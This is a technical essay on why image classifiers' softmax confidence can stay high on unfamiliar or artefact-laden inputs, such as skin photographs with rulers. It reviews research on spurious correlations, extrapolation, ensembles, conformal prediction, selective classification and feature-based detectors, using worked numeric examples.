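These experiments are good evidence that correlations in the training data can cause the problem. When researchers changed the correlation in the coloured digits, detection changed too. On ImageNet, removing the learned spurious patterns removed most of the confidence. But the first experiment measured how well a score ranked images, and the second measured the probability of one class, so neither shows how much confidence a ruler would add to a photograph of a lesion.

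Most of the test images also differ from a photograph of a nevus beside a ruler because they have no correct label. An empty lake is neither a waterbird nor a landbird, so the best response is to reject it. The nevus photograph has a correct label, and the features of the nevus can oppose the ruler's effect, as they did in the two-feature example. The ruler photographs used by Anthony and Kamnitsas differ in another way, because their networks were trained on images without rulers.

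A few of the ImageNet photographs come closer to the ruler case. Neuhaus and colleagues found pictures of bees on a bird feeder that four classifiers all labelled as hummingbirds. The feeder influenced the label more than the bees did, even though "bee" is one of the classes. Water jets are also more common in ImageNet's pictures of fireboats than of fountains, and the classifiers labelled many fountains with jets as fireboats.

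The researchers picked the bee pictures because all four classifiers made the same mistake on them. The pictures therefore show that a spurious feature can override a real object, but not how often it does or what the classifiers would have predicted for the same bees without the feeder. Neuhaus and colleagues changed the predicted class of existing photographs by adding spurious features with an image generator. But the classifier's confidence guided the generator, so the edits could have included other changes that raised it. A fairer test would add the same feeder to many photographs of bees without using the classifier to guide the edits, and measure how each prediction and its confidence changed.

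## What else raises confidence on unfamiliar images, and when does it fall as expected?

A network can be confident about an unfamiliar input even without a spurious feature. Many networks extrapolate trends from their training data far beyond that data, and softmax confidence rises the further a trend continues. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that this can push confidence arbitrarily close to 1 in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*.

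### Confidence far from the training data

Their theorem covers networks built from weighted sums and ReLUs. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning its input space divides into finitely many regions, and within each one every logit changes linearly with the input.

One input is enough to show the effect. Suppose a network receives a single number, x, and has to distinguish class A, whose training examples lie around x = 1, from class B, whose examples lie around x = 3. It has two ReLUs, max(0, x − 1) and max(0, x − 3), and training has produced this difference between the two logits:

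ℓ_B − ℓ_A = 2 max(0, x − 1) − 1.5 max(0, x − 3) − 2

| x | Difference | Prediction and confidence |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −2 | A, 0.88 |
| 1 | −2 | A, 0.88 |
| 2 | 0 | a tie, 0.50 |
| 3 | 2 | B, 0.88 |
| 5 | 3 | B, 0.95 |
| 10 | 5.5 | B, 0.996 |
| 20 | 10.5 | B, 0.99997 |

The network's confidence is highest at x = 20, where there were no training examples. Above x = 3 the line is straight, so every further step adds 0.5 to the difference. Below x = 1 the line is flat, so confidence stays at 0.88 however far x falls.

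The proof for images with many pixels works in the same way. If one multiplies an input x by a growing number α, the result eventually enters a region that it never leaves, because there are only finitely many regions. In that last region, the logit of class k is

ℓₖ(αx) = α(vₖ · x) + aₖ

where vₖ contains the slopes and aₖ is a constant. The class whose logit rises fastest pulls ahead of the others in proportion to α, and its probability tends to 1. This happens for almost every starting input, provided that no two classes have identical slopes in the region. The flat part of the example violates that condition, since both logits have a slope of 0 there. Hein and colleagues think a normally trained network would hardly ever do so.

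Temperature scaling doesn't help, because dividing every logit by the same number just means α has to be larger. A radial basis function network, which computes its logits from the distances between an input and the training examples, does avoid the problem. Hein and colleagues also prove that it gives every class nearly the same probability when the input is far from all the training examples.

### Can extrapolation explain a ruler?

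Pixel values can't grow without limit. If x could not exceed 4 in the example, confidence could not exceed 0.92. Hein and colleagues therefore acknowledge that their theorem doesn't directly apply to images, but they tested the same construction on them. They multiplied the pixel values in pictures of random noise until a network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for house numbers. Most of the resulting pictures had pixel values outside the permitted range, so the researchers cut those values back to the range's limits. The networks' confidence was still above 95% on between 98.7% and 99.9% of the pictures.

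A classifier can therefore be highly confident on strange images even when pixel values are bounded. But these images were much stranger than a skin photo with a ruler in it, where the ruler only replaces a strip of skin with other ordinary pixel values. Multiplying uniform noise by 8.1 pushes about 88% of its values over the limit, and those values end up at full brightness.

Extrapolation could still contribute inside the network if a ruler pushes a hidden feature beyond its training range, as in the two-feature example. That feature must also count towards some class. Extrapolation can therefore increase the effect of a learned correlation, but it doesn't replace the correlation as an explanation.

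Pearce and colleagues argue that examples with one or two input dimensions give a misleading picture of deep networks. Magnifying a training example is the most obvious way to make an outlier in one dimension, but it is an odd way to make an unfamiliar photograph. They tried to measure how much extrapolation matters by training a ResNet18 on each of five standard image collections and testing it on the other four. Entropy had an average AUROC of 88.4%. They got 92.6% with a density estimate fitted to the activations in the last hidden layer, which flags any image outside the clusters of training images, even where the softmax is certain.

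Pearce and colleagues attribute the gain of 4.2 points mainly to extrapolation. They attribute the remaining 7.4 points to feature overlap, where an unfamiliar image and a familiar one produce the same activations in a layer, so no score computed from that layer can separate them. The split is rough because the 4.2 points also include the effect of familiar images that should get low confidence because they lie between two classes, and any weakness in the density estimate counts as overlap. The shares also varied between image collections. Extrapolation accounted for 9.7 points and overlap for 1.5 with pictures of clothing, compared with 2.0 and 17.5 with CIFAR-100.

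Overlap better explains the case where a ruler activates a feature learned from hairs. The ruler can raise confidence by activating that feature in the wrong place, even if the activation is similar to those seen in training.

### Images evolved to fool a network

The best-known cases of misplaced confidence come from *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014), which searched for them by altering images at random over many generations and keeping the versions that a network classified most confidently. After 200 generations, a digit classifier had a median confidence of 99.99% in images that no human would recognise as digits. A network trained on ImageNet was harder to fool. Altering individual pixels for 20,000 generations produced a median confidence of only 22%, although confidence reached 99% for 45 of the 1,000 classes. Using a method that generates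 regular patterns instead produced a median of 88% after 5,000 generations.

The patterned images often contained a feature of the class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball, and many repeated it. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies, confidence often fell slightly, so the repetition had raised confidence. The marks on a ruler also repeat one element, and each mark might add to confidence in the same way.

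The search explains why these confidences are so extreme. When Hein and colleagues similarly adjusted noise images to maximise confidence, the average reached 100% for all four of their networks. Such results show that high-confidence images exist close to almost any starting point, but not how often a camera will produce one. Rulers, unlike these images, aren't designed to maximise a classifier's confidence.

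### Why confidence usually falls

Without a search, the networks in Hein and colleagues' experiments behaved more as expected. Their CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 95% on its own test images, compared with 80% on house numbers, 76% on CIFAR-100 and 74% on photographs of classrooms. Its confidence was still high on images outside the known classes, but lower than on familiar ones.

Part of the reason lies in the output layer. Pearce and colleagues found that training gives the classes weight vectors of similar length that point away from one another about as evenly as possible, ideally 120 degrees apart when there are three classes. This leaves a region in the middle where no class is far ahead, and an image that produces weak activations lands there. To test whether this arrangement matters, they fixed the output weights in several positions and trained the rest of a network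 to recognise three digits. Accuracy was around 99.5% for every arrangement, but only the network with evenly spaced weights detected pictures of clothing as unfamiliar about as well as one with freely trained weights.

They also tested a digit classifier on about 100 million random black-and-white images of 9 by 9 pixels and examined the ones it was most confident about for each digit. All of these contained noisy traces of the digit. High confidence on random input therefore seems to depend on chance resemblance to a class, which also fits the baseball stitching in the evolved images.

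Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that, more generally, a network's predictions tend to drift towards a constant as inputs become stranger. This constant is the best prediction the network could make without any input. For a classifier, it is the share of each class in the training data. They observed the drift in image and text models on eight datasets, with changes such as blur, noise and sketches in place of photographs. They measured strangeness by training a simple classifier to separate the new inputs from the training data. The more easily it could do this, the closer the original network's predictions usually were to the constant.

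This appears to happen because strange inputs produce smaller activations in the later layers, so the output depends mostly on the constants that the network adds at each layer. In the networks that Kang and colleagues examined, those constants alone produced roughly the class shares.

This is good evidence for the original assumption, and it comes from covariate shift, which also includes a lesion beside a ruler. But when a network's output drifts towards the class shares in its training data, its confidence falls only if the classes are fairly balanced. If 85% of a dermatology network's training photographs show nevi, its output should approach 85% for nevus as a picture becomes more blurred. If it had classified a borderline lesion as a nevus with a confidence of 0.60, blurring the picture would then raise that confidence.

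Kang and colleagues also report two exceptions. When they altered digits to mislead a classifier, the activations grew and the predictions moved away from the class shares. The other exception was a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. Blurring the faces made its predictions drift towards the constant, as expected, but adding speckled noise had the opposite effect, with larger activations and higher estimated ages. The researchers suggest that the network had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

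This result is the closest parallel to a ruler in these experiments, although the wrinkle explanation is a guess and the network predicts a number instead of a class. The noise was unfamiliar, but it may have resembled a feature the network had learned to use, which would explain why the network responded more strongly.

### What the familiarity hypothesis predicts for a ruler

Dietterich and Guyer hold that logits fall on new objects because familiar features are missing, and that novelty itself has little effect. Applied to a ruler beside an intact lesion, their hypothesis predicts no fall in confidence. Let a be the change that the ruler causes in the activations. The logit of class k then changes by

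wₖ · a

where wₖ contains the weights for that class. If the lesion remains fully visible and the ruler activates no learned feature, a is zero and nothing changes. The toy network with three features, which gave a lesion 93.6% for melanoma, illustrates this and three other possibilities:

| Effect of the ruler | Edge, pigment, surface | Highest logit | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activates no learned feature | 2, 1, 0 | 4 | 93.6% |
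| Hides half of the irregular edge | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 57.4% |
| Has marks that resemble an irregular edge | 3, 1, 0 | 6 | 99.3% |
| Has a shine that resembles a waxy surface | 2, 1, 1 | 3 | 70.5% |

The familiarity hypothesis by itself predicts that confidence will stay level when the ruler lies beside the lesion and fall when the ruler covers part of the lesion. Explaining a rise requires the further assumption that the ruler activates a feature with a positive weight for the predicted class.

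The evidence from Anthony and Kamnitsas fits this division. Their near-chance AUROC for softmax confidence is compatible with rulers mostly not changing confidence. Explaining the individual pairs in which confidence rose requires the extra assumption.

Dietterich and Guyer similarly predict that when an image contains both a familiar object and a new one, the familiar object will keep the highest logit high and the new object will go undetected. They did not test this prediction, but they did test the opposite case, in which a known object is hard to see. When the known objects in a set of photographs were blurred, the AUROC for separating known objects from new ones fell from 67% to 54%. A detector could therefore raise a false alarm over a partly hidden lesion and miss a fully visible ruler.

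New objects can also share features with known ones. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) describes a "familiarity trap", in which a classifier confidently confuses a new category with a similar known one. For example, a classifier might mistake a skin disease that isn't among its categories for melanoma because the two look alike.

### When to expect a rise or a fall

Most of these findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of input:

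| Input | Expected confidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated picture, such as a house number | usually lower | It contains few features of the known classes |
| Blurred or partly hidden lesion | usually lower, if the classes are balanced | Familiar features are missing |
| Unknown disease that resembles a known one | high | The diseases share features |
| Intact lesion beside an object that activates no learned feature | unchanged | The lesion's features are still there |
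| Intact lesion beside an object that activates a feature of the predicted class | higher | The object adds to the leading logit |
| Intact lesion beside an object that activates a feature of another class | lower, unless the prediction changes and the new class leads by more | The object narrows or reverses the gap between the logits |
| Image from a search for high confidence | close to 1 | The search keeps whatever raises the leading class's probability |
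| Input multiplied without limit | approaches 1 | The logits follow straight lines, but real pixels have a limit |

In practice, nobody knows beforehand which features a given ruler will activate. The table also covers artefacts that confidence scores can partly detect, as they did with some ink marks.

Small alterations may also reduce confidence more easily on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, as Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025) report in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Their detector searches for the lowest confidence that small alterations to each image can produce. With an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, it cut FPR95 on unfamiliar images that resemble the known classes by more than 10% compared with the best earlier methods. The detector might miss an image in which a ruler adds to the leading logit, because a wider gap between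 the logits usually takes a larger alteration to close.

### Larger pretrained models

Pretraining on a large, varied collection should reduce feature overlap, because the network learns more features for telling things apart. Pearce and colleagues tested this by taking an EfficientNet, an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, and training it further on satellite images, cancer images, pets, flowers or bean leaves. Softmax confidence separated each collection from the other four with an average AUROC of 99.0%, and the density estimate reached 100.0%. But this is an easy test, because images from different collections, such as a cancer image and a photograph of a cat, look very different. Pearce and colleagues warn that softmax confidence may work less well on OOD data that doesn't come from an unrelated dataset.

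Many newer detectors use CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to score an image against a written description of each class. A softmax can turn these scores into probabilities. The assumption that unfamiliar images get lower confidence is still used with CLIP. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a baseline for medical images in which a low score marks an input as probably OOD.

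Larger versions of CLIP seem to detect unknown objects somewhat better. *RUNA* (2025) compared versions with 150 million to 430 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. In four tests, the largest version's AUROC ranged from 73% to 92%, which was 3 to 7 points higher than the smallest version's. Size may not explain the whole difference, because the largest version also used higher-resolution images. *Beyond Raw Similarity* (2026) argues that the match between image and text in such models is often too brittle under distribution shift to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs reliably.

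An unknown object is still an easier case than a ruler beside a known lesion, where the best-matching description may be correct. Pretraining is most likely to help with the ruler if it teaches the model to treat the artefact as a separate object, as a class for bird feeders may have done for the ConvNeXt-L.

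## Which uncertainty methods inherit the problem?

Alternatives to softmax confidence include using the logits differently, repeating the prediction with random changes to the network, and training several networks. A ruler that adds to the evidence for one class can mislead all of these methods, because they all rely on networks trained on the same images.

### Entropy, maximum logit and energy

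With two classes, softmax confidence and entropy rank images identically. If the logits differ by d, the confidence is

1 / (1 + exp(−|d|))

With two classes, the maximum softmax probability rises and the entropy falls as the absolute difference between the logits, |d|, grows. Both scores therefore rank images by uncertainty in the same order and have the same AUROC. With more classes the rankings can differ, because entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is divided.

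The energy score and the maximum logit, which is simply the highest logit, also reflect the overall level of the logits. This helps with unknown objects that activate few features, but not with an artefact that activates more of them. The toy network with features for edge, pigment and surface shows what can happen:

| Ruler | Activations | Softmax confidence | Entropy | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
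| None | 2, 1, 0 | 93.6% | 0.27 | 4 | −4.07 |
| Marks like an irregular edge | 3, 1, 0 | 99.3% | 0.04 | 6 | −6.01 |
| The same marks and a strong waxy shine | 3, 1, 2 | 49.9% | 0.71 | 4 | −4.70 |

The ruler's edge-like marks make the photograph look more familiar on all four scores. When the ruler also has a waxy shine, it supports two classes at once, so confidence drops and entropy rises. But the maximum logit is the same as without the ruler, and the energy is lower, which wrongly suggests a more familiar image.

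In Ming and colleagues' bird experiments, when 70% of the backgrounds matched the birds, the energy score accepted unrelated images at a rate about 10 percentage points lower than softmax confidence did. But it accepted almost as many of the empty scenes, which shared the spurious feature, as softmax confidence did.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T, usually chosen to make confidence match accuracy on held-out images. With two classes, the confidence becomes

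1 / (1 + exp(−|d|/T))

Temperature-scaled confidence still rises with |d| for every T, so the ranking of the images stays the same. AUROC and FPR95 depend only on that ranking, so they don't change. A temperature of 2 would lower a confidence of 0.99 to 0.91, but it would also lower the confidence of familiar images. A threshold reset to accept 95% of familiar images would therefore accept the same photographs with rulers as before.

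With three or more classes, temperature scaling can change the ranking of images by confidence. An image with logits of 3, 0 and 0 has a confidence of 0.91, and one with logits of 2, 0 and −7 has 0.88. Raising the temperature from 1 to 5 changes these values to 0.48 and 0.54, which reverses the order.

Berger and colleagues' measurements mostly fit this. For their ten-class CIFAR-10 network, temperature scaling raised the AUROC on house numbers from 93.9% to 95.1%. For a two-class network that separated enlarged hearts from collapsed lungs on X-rays, the AUROC stayed at 67.8%. For their other two-class X-ray network, it fell from 45.8% to 44.4%, which scaling alone can't explain. The reported accuracy also differs by 0.1 points, which scaling can't cause either, so the two results probably come from slightly different computations.

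ODIN, another method in the same comparison, combines temperature scaling with a slight shift of every pixel in the direction that raises the network's confidence. It assumes that this shift raises confidence more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. ODIN reached AUROCs of 84.1% and 86.2% on the two X-ray tasks, almost entirely because of the pixel shift. A score from the output layer can therefore do well where plain confidence fails. But the unfamiliar images in these tasks showed other diseases, and an image containing a ruler that supports the predicted class might respond to the shift much as a familiar image does.

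### Dropout and ensembles

Monte Carlo dropout repeats a prediction many times, each time setting a different random subset of the network's activations to zero, and averages the probabilities. If a prediction depends on a few activations, it should vary between repetitions, which lowers the average confidence.

A ruler's influence may not vary much, however. In the two-feature classifier, the ruler adds 4 to the evidence for melanoma and gives an unclear lesion a confidence of 0.99. Suppose a single activation carries this evidence, and dropout removes it one time in five and otherwise scales it up to keep the average the same. The average confidence falls to 0.92. If 100 activations each carry an equal part, the total evidence changes little from one run to the next, and the average confidence stays at about 0.99. Training with dropout tends to spread evidence across activations this way,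 because the network can't depend on any single one.

A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained on the same images, with different starting weights and a different order of examples. Its output is the average of their probabilities. The entropy of that average has two parts:

entropy of the average = average entropy of the members + disagreement

If two members of an ensemble give melanoma probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, each prediction has an entropy of only 0.06, but the averaged prediction has an entropy of 0.69. Disagreement accounts for the other 0.64 (the figures are rounded). If both give 0.99, the disagreement is zero and the ensemble is as confident as either member.

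Members trained on the same correlation will often both give 0.99. Berger and colleagues found only small gains from either method in their X-ray tests:

| Method | AUROC, enlarged heart or collapsed lung; fractures unknown | AUROC, lung opacity or pleural effusion; fractures and pneumonia unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence of one network | 67.8% | 45.8% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 69.6% | 51.9% |
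| Deep ensemble | 70.4% | 44.5% |

In *Agree to Disagree*, Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) tested ensembles on data with a known spurious correlation. On Waterbirds, a single network was 86.0% accurate and an ensemble of two was 85.8%. They attribute the members' lack of diversity to simplicity bias, which leads every member to the same easy feature. They also trained networks on five CIFAR-10 classes and tested them on CIFAR-100 images. Ensembles of four networks and Monte Carlo dropout both assigned many of these unfamiliar images to a class with a probability above 0.9.

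*Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) finds that ensembles help with spurious image features that correlate weakly with several classes. It distinguishes these from features that correlate with exactly one wrong class, such as a sea background, which correlates with ships. A ruler that mostly accompanied melanoma would be like the sea background.

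But ensembles can also reduce the harm from a strong correlation. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021) describes a test with handwritten digits in which ten pixels revealed the label in every training image. Ensembles of convolutional networks, the usual design for images, reached 73.0% accuracy. Bayesian networks, which average over many plausible settings of the weights, did significantly worse than the ensembles but better than a single network. The ensembles' accuracy was still far below the 99% or so that convolutional networks usually reach on ordinary digits.

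Pagliardini and colleagues made ensembles more useful by training the members to disagree. They train one network normally, then train another to fit the same labels while contradicting the first on unlabelled images from a different distribution. If the two networks give such an image melanoma probabilities a and b, the penalty is

−log(a(1 − b) + b(1 − a))

This penalty is 3.92 when both probabilities are 0.99, but only 0.02 when one is 0.99 and the other 0.01. The second network therefore has to find a different feature that also fits the training labels. On tissue slides from a new hospital, the better of two such networks was 88.8% accurate, compared with 80.3% for an ordinary network and 80.9% for an ordinary ensemble. The networks had not seen slides from that hospital, because the unlabelled slides came from a different one. In the CIFAR test, most of the probabilities fell below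 0.7.

The improvement suggests that averaging can work, and that ordinary ensembles fail because their members are too similar. But the method needs unlabelled images that combine features in new ways, such as rulers beside harmless moles. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that poorly chosen images can introduce another shortcut.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives each image a set of possible labels and guarantees how often the set contains the true label. The method runs a trained classifier on labelled calibration images and records the probability that the classifier gives each image's true label. With 999 calibration images and a target of 99%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest of these probabilities. The set for a new image contains every label whose probability is at least that high.

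The guarantee requires the new image to be exchangeable with the calibration images, meaning that every order of the 1,000 images is equally likely. The probability the classifier assigns to the new image's true label is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. It can fall below the threshold only if it is among the ten lowest, which happens at most 1% of the time. This argument doesn't require a good classifier, but a change in how often rulers appear with each diagnosis breaks exchangeability.

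In the two-feature example, the 99% target gives a threshold of 0.11 at the training hospital, and 12% of lesions get both labels. At the second hospital, where the lines are unrelated to the diagnosis, the sets contain the true label only 75% of the time, and only 51% of the time for lesions whose lines point to the wrong diagnosis.

Recalibrating on labelled images from the second hospital would restore the 99% coverage, but about 90% of lesions would then get both labels, so the sets would rarely help a doctor decide. The guarantee also holds only on average over all images. Even at the training hospital, coverage is 89% for the 8% of lesions whose lines are more typical of the other diagnosis.

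### Uncertainty about the label and about the input

Li and colleagues argue that improvements of this kind can't solve OOD detection, because the methods still measure uncertainty about which known label applies, not whether the image comes from the training distribution. That uncertainty can be high for a familiar image that is ambiguous and low for an unfamiliar one that clearly fits a known label.

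Their experiments cover both mismatches. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so even a good classifier should be unsure of the label. Confidence-based scores had an AUROC of only about 60% when separating these photographs from ImageNet-OOD, a collection of classes absent from ImageNet. In the opposite case, a small network trained on cars and trucks was as confident that dogs were trucks as it was about real trucks. ImageNet classifiers were also confident about pictures of striped textures, and no confidence-based score separated these from familiar images much better than chance.

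Li and colleagues then tested 14 ImageNet classifiers on three collections of unfamiliar images. On average, softmax confidence had an FPR95 of 66.5%, and the maximum logit, entropy and energy were all above 60%. The table compares a standard network with a much larger one, the biggest version of DINOv2, which learned from images across the internet:

| Network | Unfamiliar images | FPR95, softmax confidence | FPR95, maximum logit |
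|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | ImageNet-OOD | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| ResNet50 | Textures | 66.2% | 54.4% |
| Largest DINOv2 | ImageNet-OOD | 56.2% | 44.8% |
| Largest DINOv2 | Textures | 48.0% | 34.4% |

Scale helped considerably, but the best of these detectors still accepted a third of the unfamiliar images. The maximum logit also isn't reliably better than softmax confidence, since it was worse for ResNet50 on ImageNet-OOD.

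A related problem is that hidden features may not contain the information needed to detect unfamiliar images. A network can learn to classify airplanes, cats and trucks without learning what separates cats from dogs. When Li and colleagues tested such a network on images of dogs, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%. To estimate how much information the features contained, they trained a linear classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real detector could not be trained this way. Even with features from the largest DINOv2 model, the classifier's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than 5 points below 100%. Li and colleagues call this gap irreducible, but a more flexible classifier might narrow it.

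Much of the remaining error came from features that don't help separate the two groups. Keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that worked best for one collection made detection worse on others, and nobody knows in advance which artefact will appear. Adding the softmax score to the Mahalanobis score helped on textures but gave no clear advantage on the other two collections.

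Ensembles and other Bayesian methods estimate epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the right model when data are limited. More training data reduce this uncertainty, even though unfamiliar images remain just as unfamiliar. Li and colleagues demonstrated this with a Bayesian output layer on top of fixed features. As they added training data, the layer's uncertainty shrank and its OOD detection got worse, until it approached that of an ordinary network.

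This is weaker evidence about deep ensembles, which that experiment did not include. In a full network, very different weights can fit the same data equally well. If rulers always accompany melanoma, no amount of such data can determine whether the network should use the ruler or the lesion, so ensemble members could in principle keep disagreeing. Pagliardini and colleagues' results suggest that they usually don't, because training leads them all to the simpler feature.

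Outlier exposure adds unfamiliar images to the training data and trains the network to give every class the same probability on them. Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network this way. It detected most kinds of unknown object better, though not handwritten digits, but its accuracy on familiar classes under covariate shift fell by over 10%. Training a skin classifier this way on photographs with rulers could lower its confidence on them but also make it misdiagnose the lesions they show.

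An extra "unknown" class had similar limits. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unknown class. It then recognised bottles and cans as unknown, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

They also reject flagging images to which a generative model assigns low probability. Suppose a single measurement of each image follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for familiar images and 2 for unfamiliar ones. A perfect model of the familiar images ranks values by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 86%. Ranking them from low to high gives 92%, but choosing this rule requires knowing where the unfamiliar images lie.

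Li and colleagues recommend first deciding whether a system should handle a change in its inputs or detect it. Designers often want the prediction to stay the same despite noise or a different scanner, so they shouldn't expect that prediction to reveal the change. For detection, Li and colleagues consider adding an extra class the most natural approach when the unknown inputs share a structure and examples of them are available. They also recommend extensive pretraining on many classes, which they consider helpful but insufficient. They call for methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from another distribution.

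This advice suits the case of a ruler beside a lesion. The best outcome is a correct diagnosis unaffected by the ruler, and a separate ruler detector is feasible because rulers look alike. The experiments show that a low average error on common benchmarks is a poor reason to trust a score when the image contains an artefact nobody has tested. They don't prove that current scores are useless, since some of the tests, such as the striped textures, focus on known failures.

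### Answering only when confident

In selective prediction, a model answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold and leaves the other cases to a person. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* that this can make accuracy more unequal between groups when the training data contain a spurious correlation.

The two-feature classifier shows how. At the second hospital, the lines agree with the diagnosis in half of the photographs and disagree in the other half:

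| Minimum confidence | Share answered | Accuracy overall | Accuracy where lines agree | Accuracy where lines disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 62% | 96% | 28% |
| 0.90 | 73% | 67% | 99% | 19% |
| 0.99 | 46% | 75% | 99.8% | 11% |

A stricter confidence threshold raises overall accuracy, which makes the safeguard appear to work even though it lowers accuracy on images where the lines suggest the wrong diagnosis. On those images, the classifier is most confident when the lines influence its prediction more than the lesion does, so a stricter threshold removes a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones.

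Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which equals the model's confidence when its prediction is correct and minus that confidence when it is wrong. They measure confidence as half the difference between the two logits, so a probability of 0.5 counts as zero. They prove that for a common class of symmetric margin distributions, including bell curves, a stricter confidence threshold steadily raises a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below.

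"Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups" reports results on five datasets, each divided into groups by label and spurious feature. Average accuracy increased in all five as the confidence threshold for answering rose, but accuracy fell for blond men, a rare group in CelebA. In a dataset of sentence pairs, accuracy for the worst group improved from 65% to 75% when the model answered only half of all cases. The next-worst group improved from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them widened.

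One dataset contained chest X-rays in which fluid around the lung matched the presence of a support device, such as a chest drain, in 90% of training examples. Patients with fluid but no device were the smallest group (5,467 of 112,100 training examples) and tended to have the lowest accuracy. They are also the patients whose disease may still be untreated. A stricter threshold sometimes raised accuracy for the worst group and sometimes lowered it, but its accuracy was consistently lower than under a hypothetical model that gave the same number of right and wrong answers overall and spread its abstentions evenly across groups.

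Monte Carlo dropout gave similar results, and slightly worse ones for some groups. Jones and colleagues had more success with a training method that minimises the loss of the worst group. It made accuracy more equal across groups before any threshold was applied, and stricter thresholds then helped the worst groups too. The method needs training images labelled for the spurious feature, so it can't protect a group that nobody has identified.

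### Why softmax confidence is still good at finding errors

If a classifier's probabilities are exactly right, one minus its confidence is the probability of an error, and no other score based on the same features can do better at choosing which predictions to reject. Softmax confidence is poor at finding novel images because it does not depend on how common an image is, but that same property is therefore an advantage for finding errors.

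Jaeger and colleagues found the softmax baseline to be the best method overall for failure detection. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) compared methods on a wide range of medical images and found that no advanced method consistently beat that baseline. It used the same trained classifier for different confidence scores wherever possible, so differences in classifier accuracy are unlikely to explain the result.

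Even the best available score may not be good enough. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (2023) compared scores on four biomedical datasets with corrupted images, new disease variants, and images from other clinical sites. None of the common scores reliably prevented silent failures, which are wrong predictions made with high confidence.

The two-feature classifier shows how both findings can be true. At the training hospital, its confidence has a failure-detection AUROC of 93%, because most errors involve lesions with weak or conflicting evidence. At the second hospital, the same score from the same classifier has an AUROC of 66%, because many errors there come from lines that the classifier treats as strong evidence for the wrong diagnosis.

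## Do detectors that use hidden features avoid the problem?

A ruler can clearly change the features in a network's hidden layers even when it raises confidence at the output. The output layer reduces these features to one score per class, so many different sets of features give the same confidence. Detectors that use the hidden features can recover some of the information this step discards. How well they work depends on the layer and the artefact, and perhaps on the artefact's colour.

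### What an early layer can register

Suppose an early layer has one feature for irregular edges and another for straight lines, and a later layer adds the two together. The output layer raises the melanoma score as the sum grows. This did little harm in training, because straight lines were rare.

| Photograph | Irregular edges | Straight lines | Sum in the later layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical melanoma | 3 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
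| Typical nevus | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| The same nevus with a ruler | 1 | 2.2 | 3.2 |

The nevus with a ruler has the same features as a typical melanoma in the later layer, but different ones in the early layer. If the feature for straight lines has a standard deviation of 0.2 in the training photographs, the ruler puts its value 10 standard deviations from the average, which adds 100 to the squared Mahalanobis distance.

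Even within one layer, the output doesn't use most of the available information. With two classes, confidence depends only on the gap between the logits, a weighted sum of the features. If an artefact changes the features by a, the gap changes by w · a, where w is the difference between the two classes' weights. For an image that started at its class average, the squared Mahalanobis distance from that average grows by aᵀS⁻¹a, where S is the covariance matrix of the features. This is positive for a change in any direction. But as Li and colleagues found with cats and dogs, measuring distance doesn't help if the network never learned a feature that responds to the difference.

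Under the same two formulas, distance need not predict error. Suppose the training images have a standard deviation of 5 in one direction, which has a weight of 1 in the logit gap, and a standard deviation of 0.5 in another, which has no weight. An artefact that shifts an average image by 5 in the first direction adds only 1 to the squared distance, but it can reverse a diagnosis made with 0.99 confidence. A shift of 2 in the second direction adds 16 to the squared distance and leaves the diagnosis unchanged.

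*Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* reports that Mahalanobis methods tend to detect contextual shift well and semantic shift poorly. A ruler beside a known lesion is closer to contextual shift, so these methods should detect it relatively well.

### The best layer depends on the artefact

Most work measures the Mahalanobis distance at the last hidden layer. In *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks* (2023), Anthony and Kamnitsas measured it after every step of a ResNet18 instead. They trained the network to distinguish an enlarged heart from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, then added a grey square at a random position to the test images. Early layers detected the squares best, and the last hidden layer did poorly. A white ring was easiest to detect at a different depth. Combining the layers with weights tuned for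 one of the two shapes made detection of the other worse.

They then tested real pacemakers. They labelled half of the frontal X-rays in a large public collection by hand and trained networks to recognise fluid around the lungs, using only X-rays without support devices. In a second test, they trained on men's X-rays and used women's as the unfamiliar images. The table gives the ResNet18's AUROCs, averaged over five splits of the data:

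| Score | Pacemakers | Women's X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 58.4% | 57.0% |
| Deep ensemble | 59.7% | 58.3% |
| Mahalanobis, last hidden layer | 57.1% | 55.6% |
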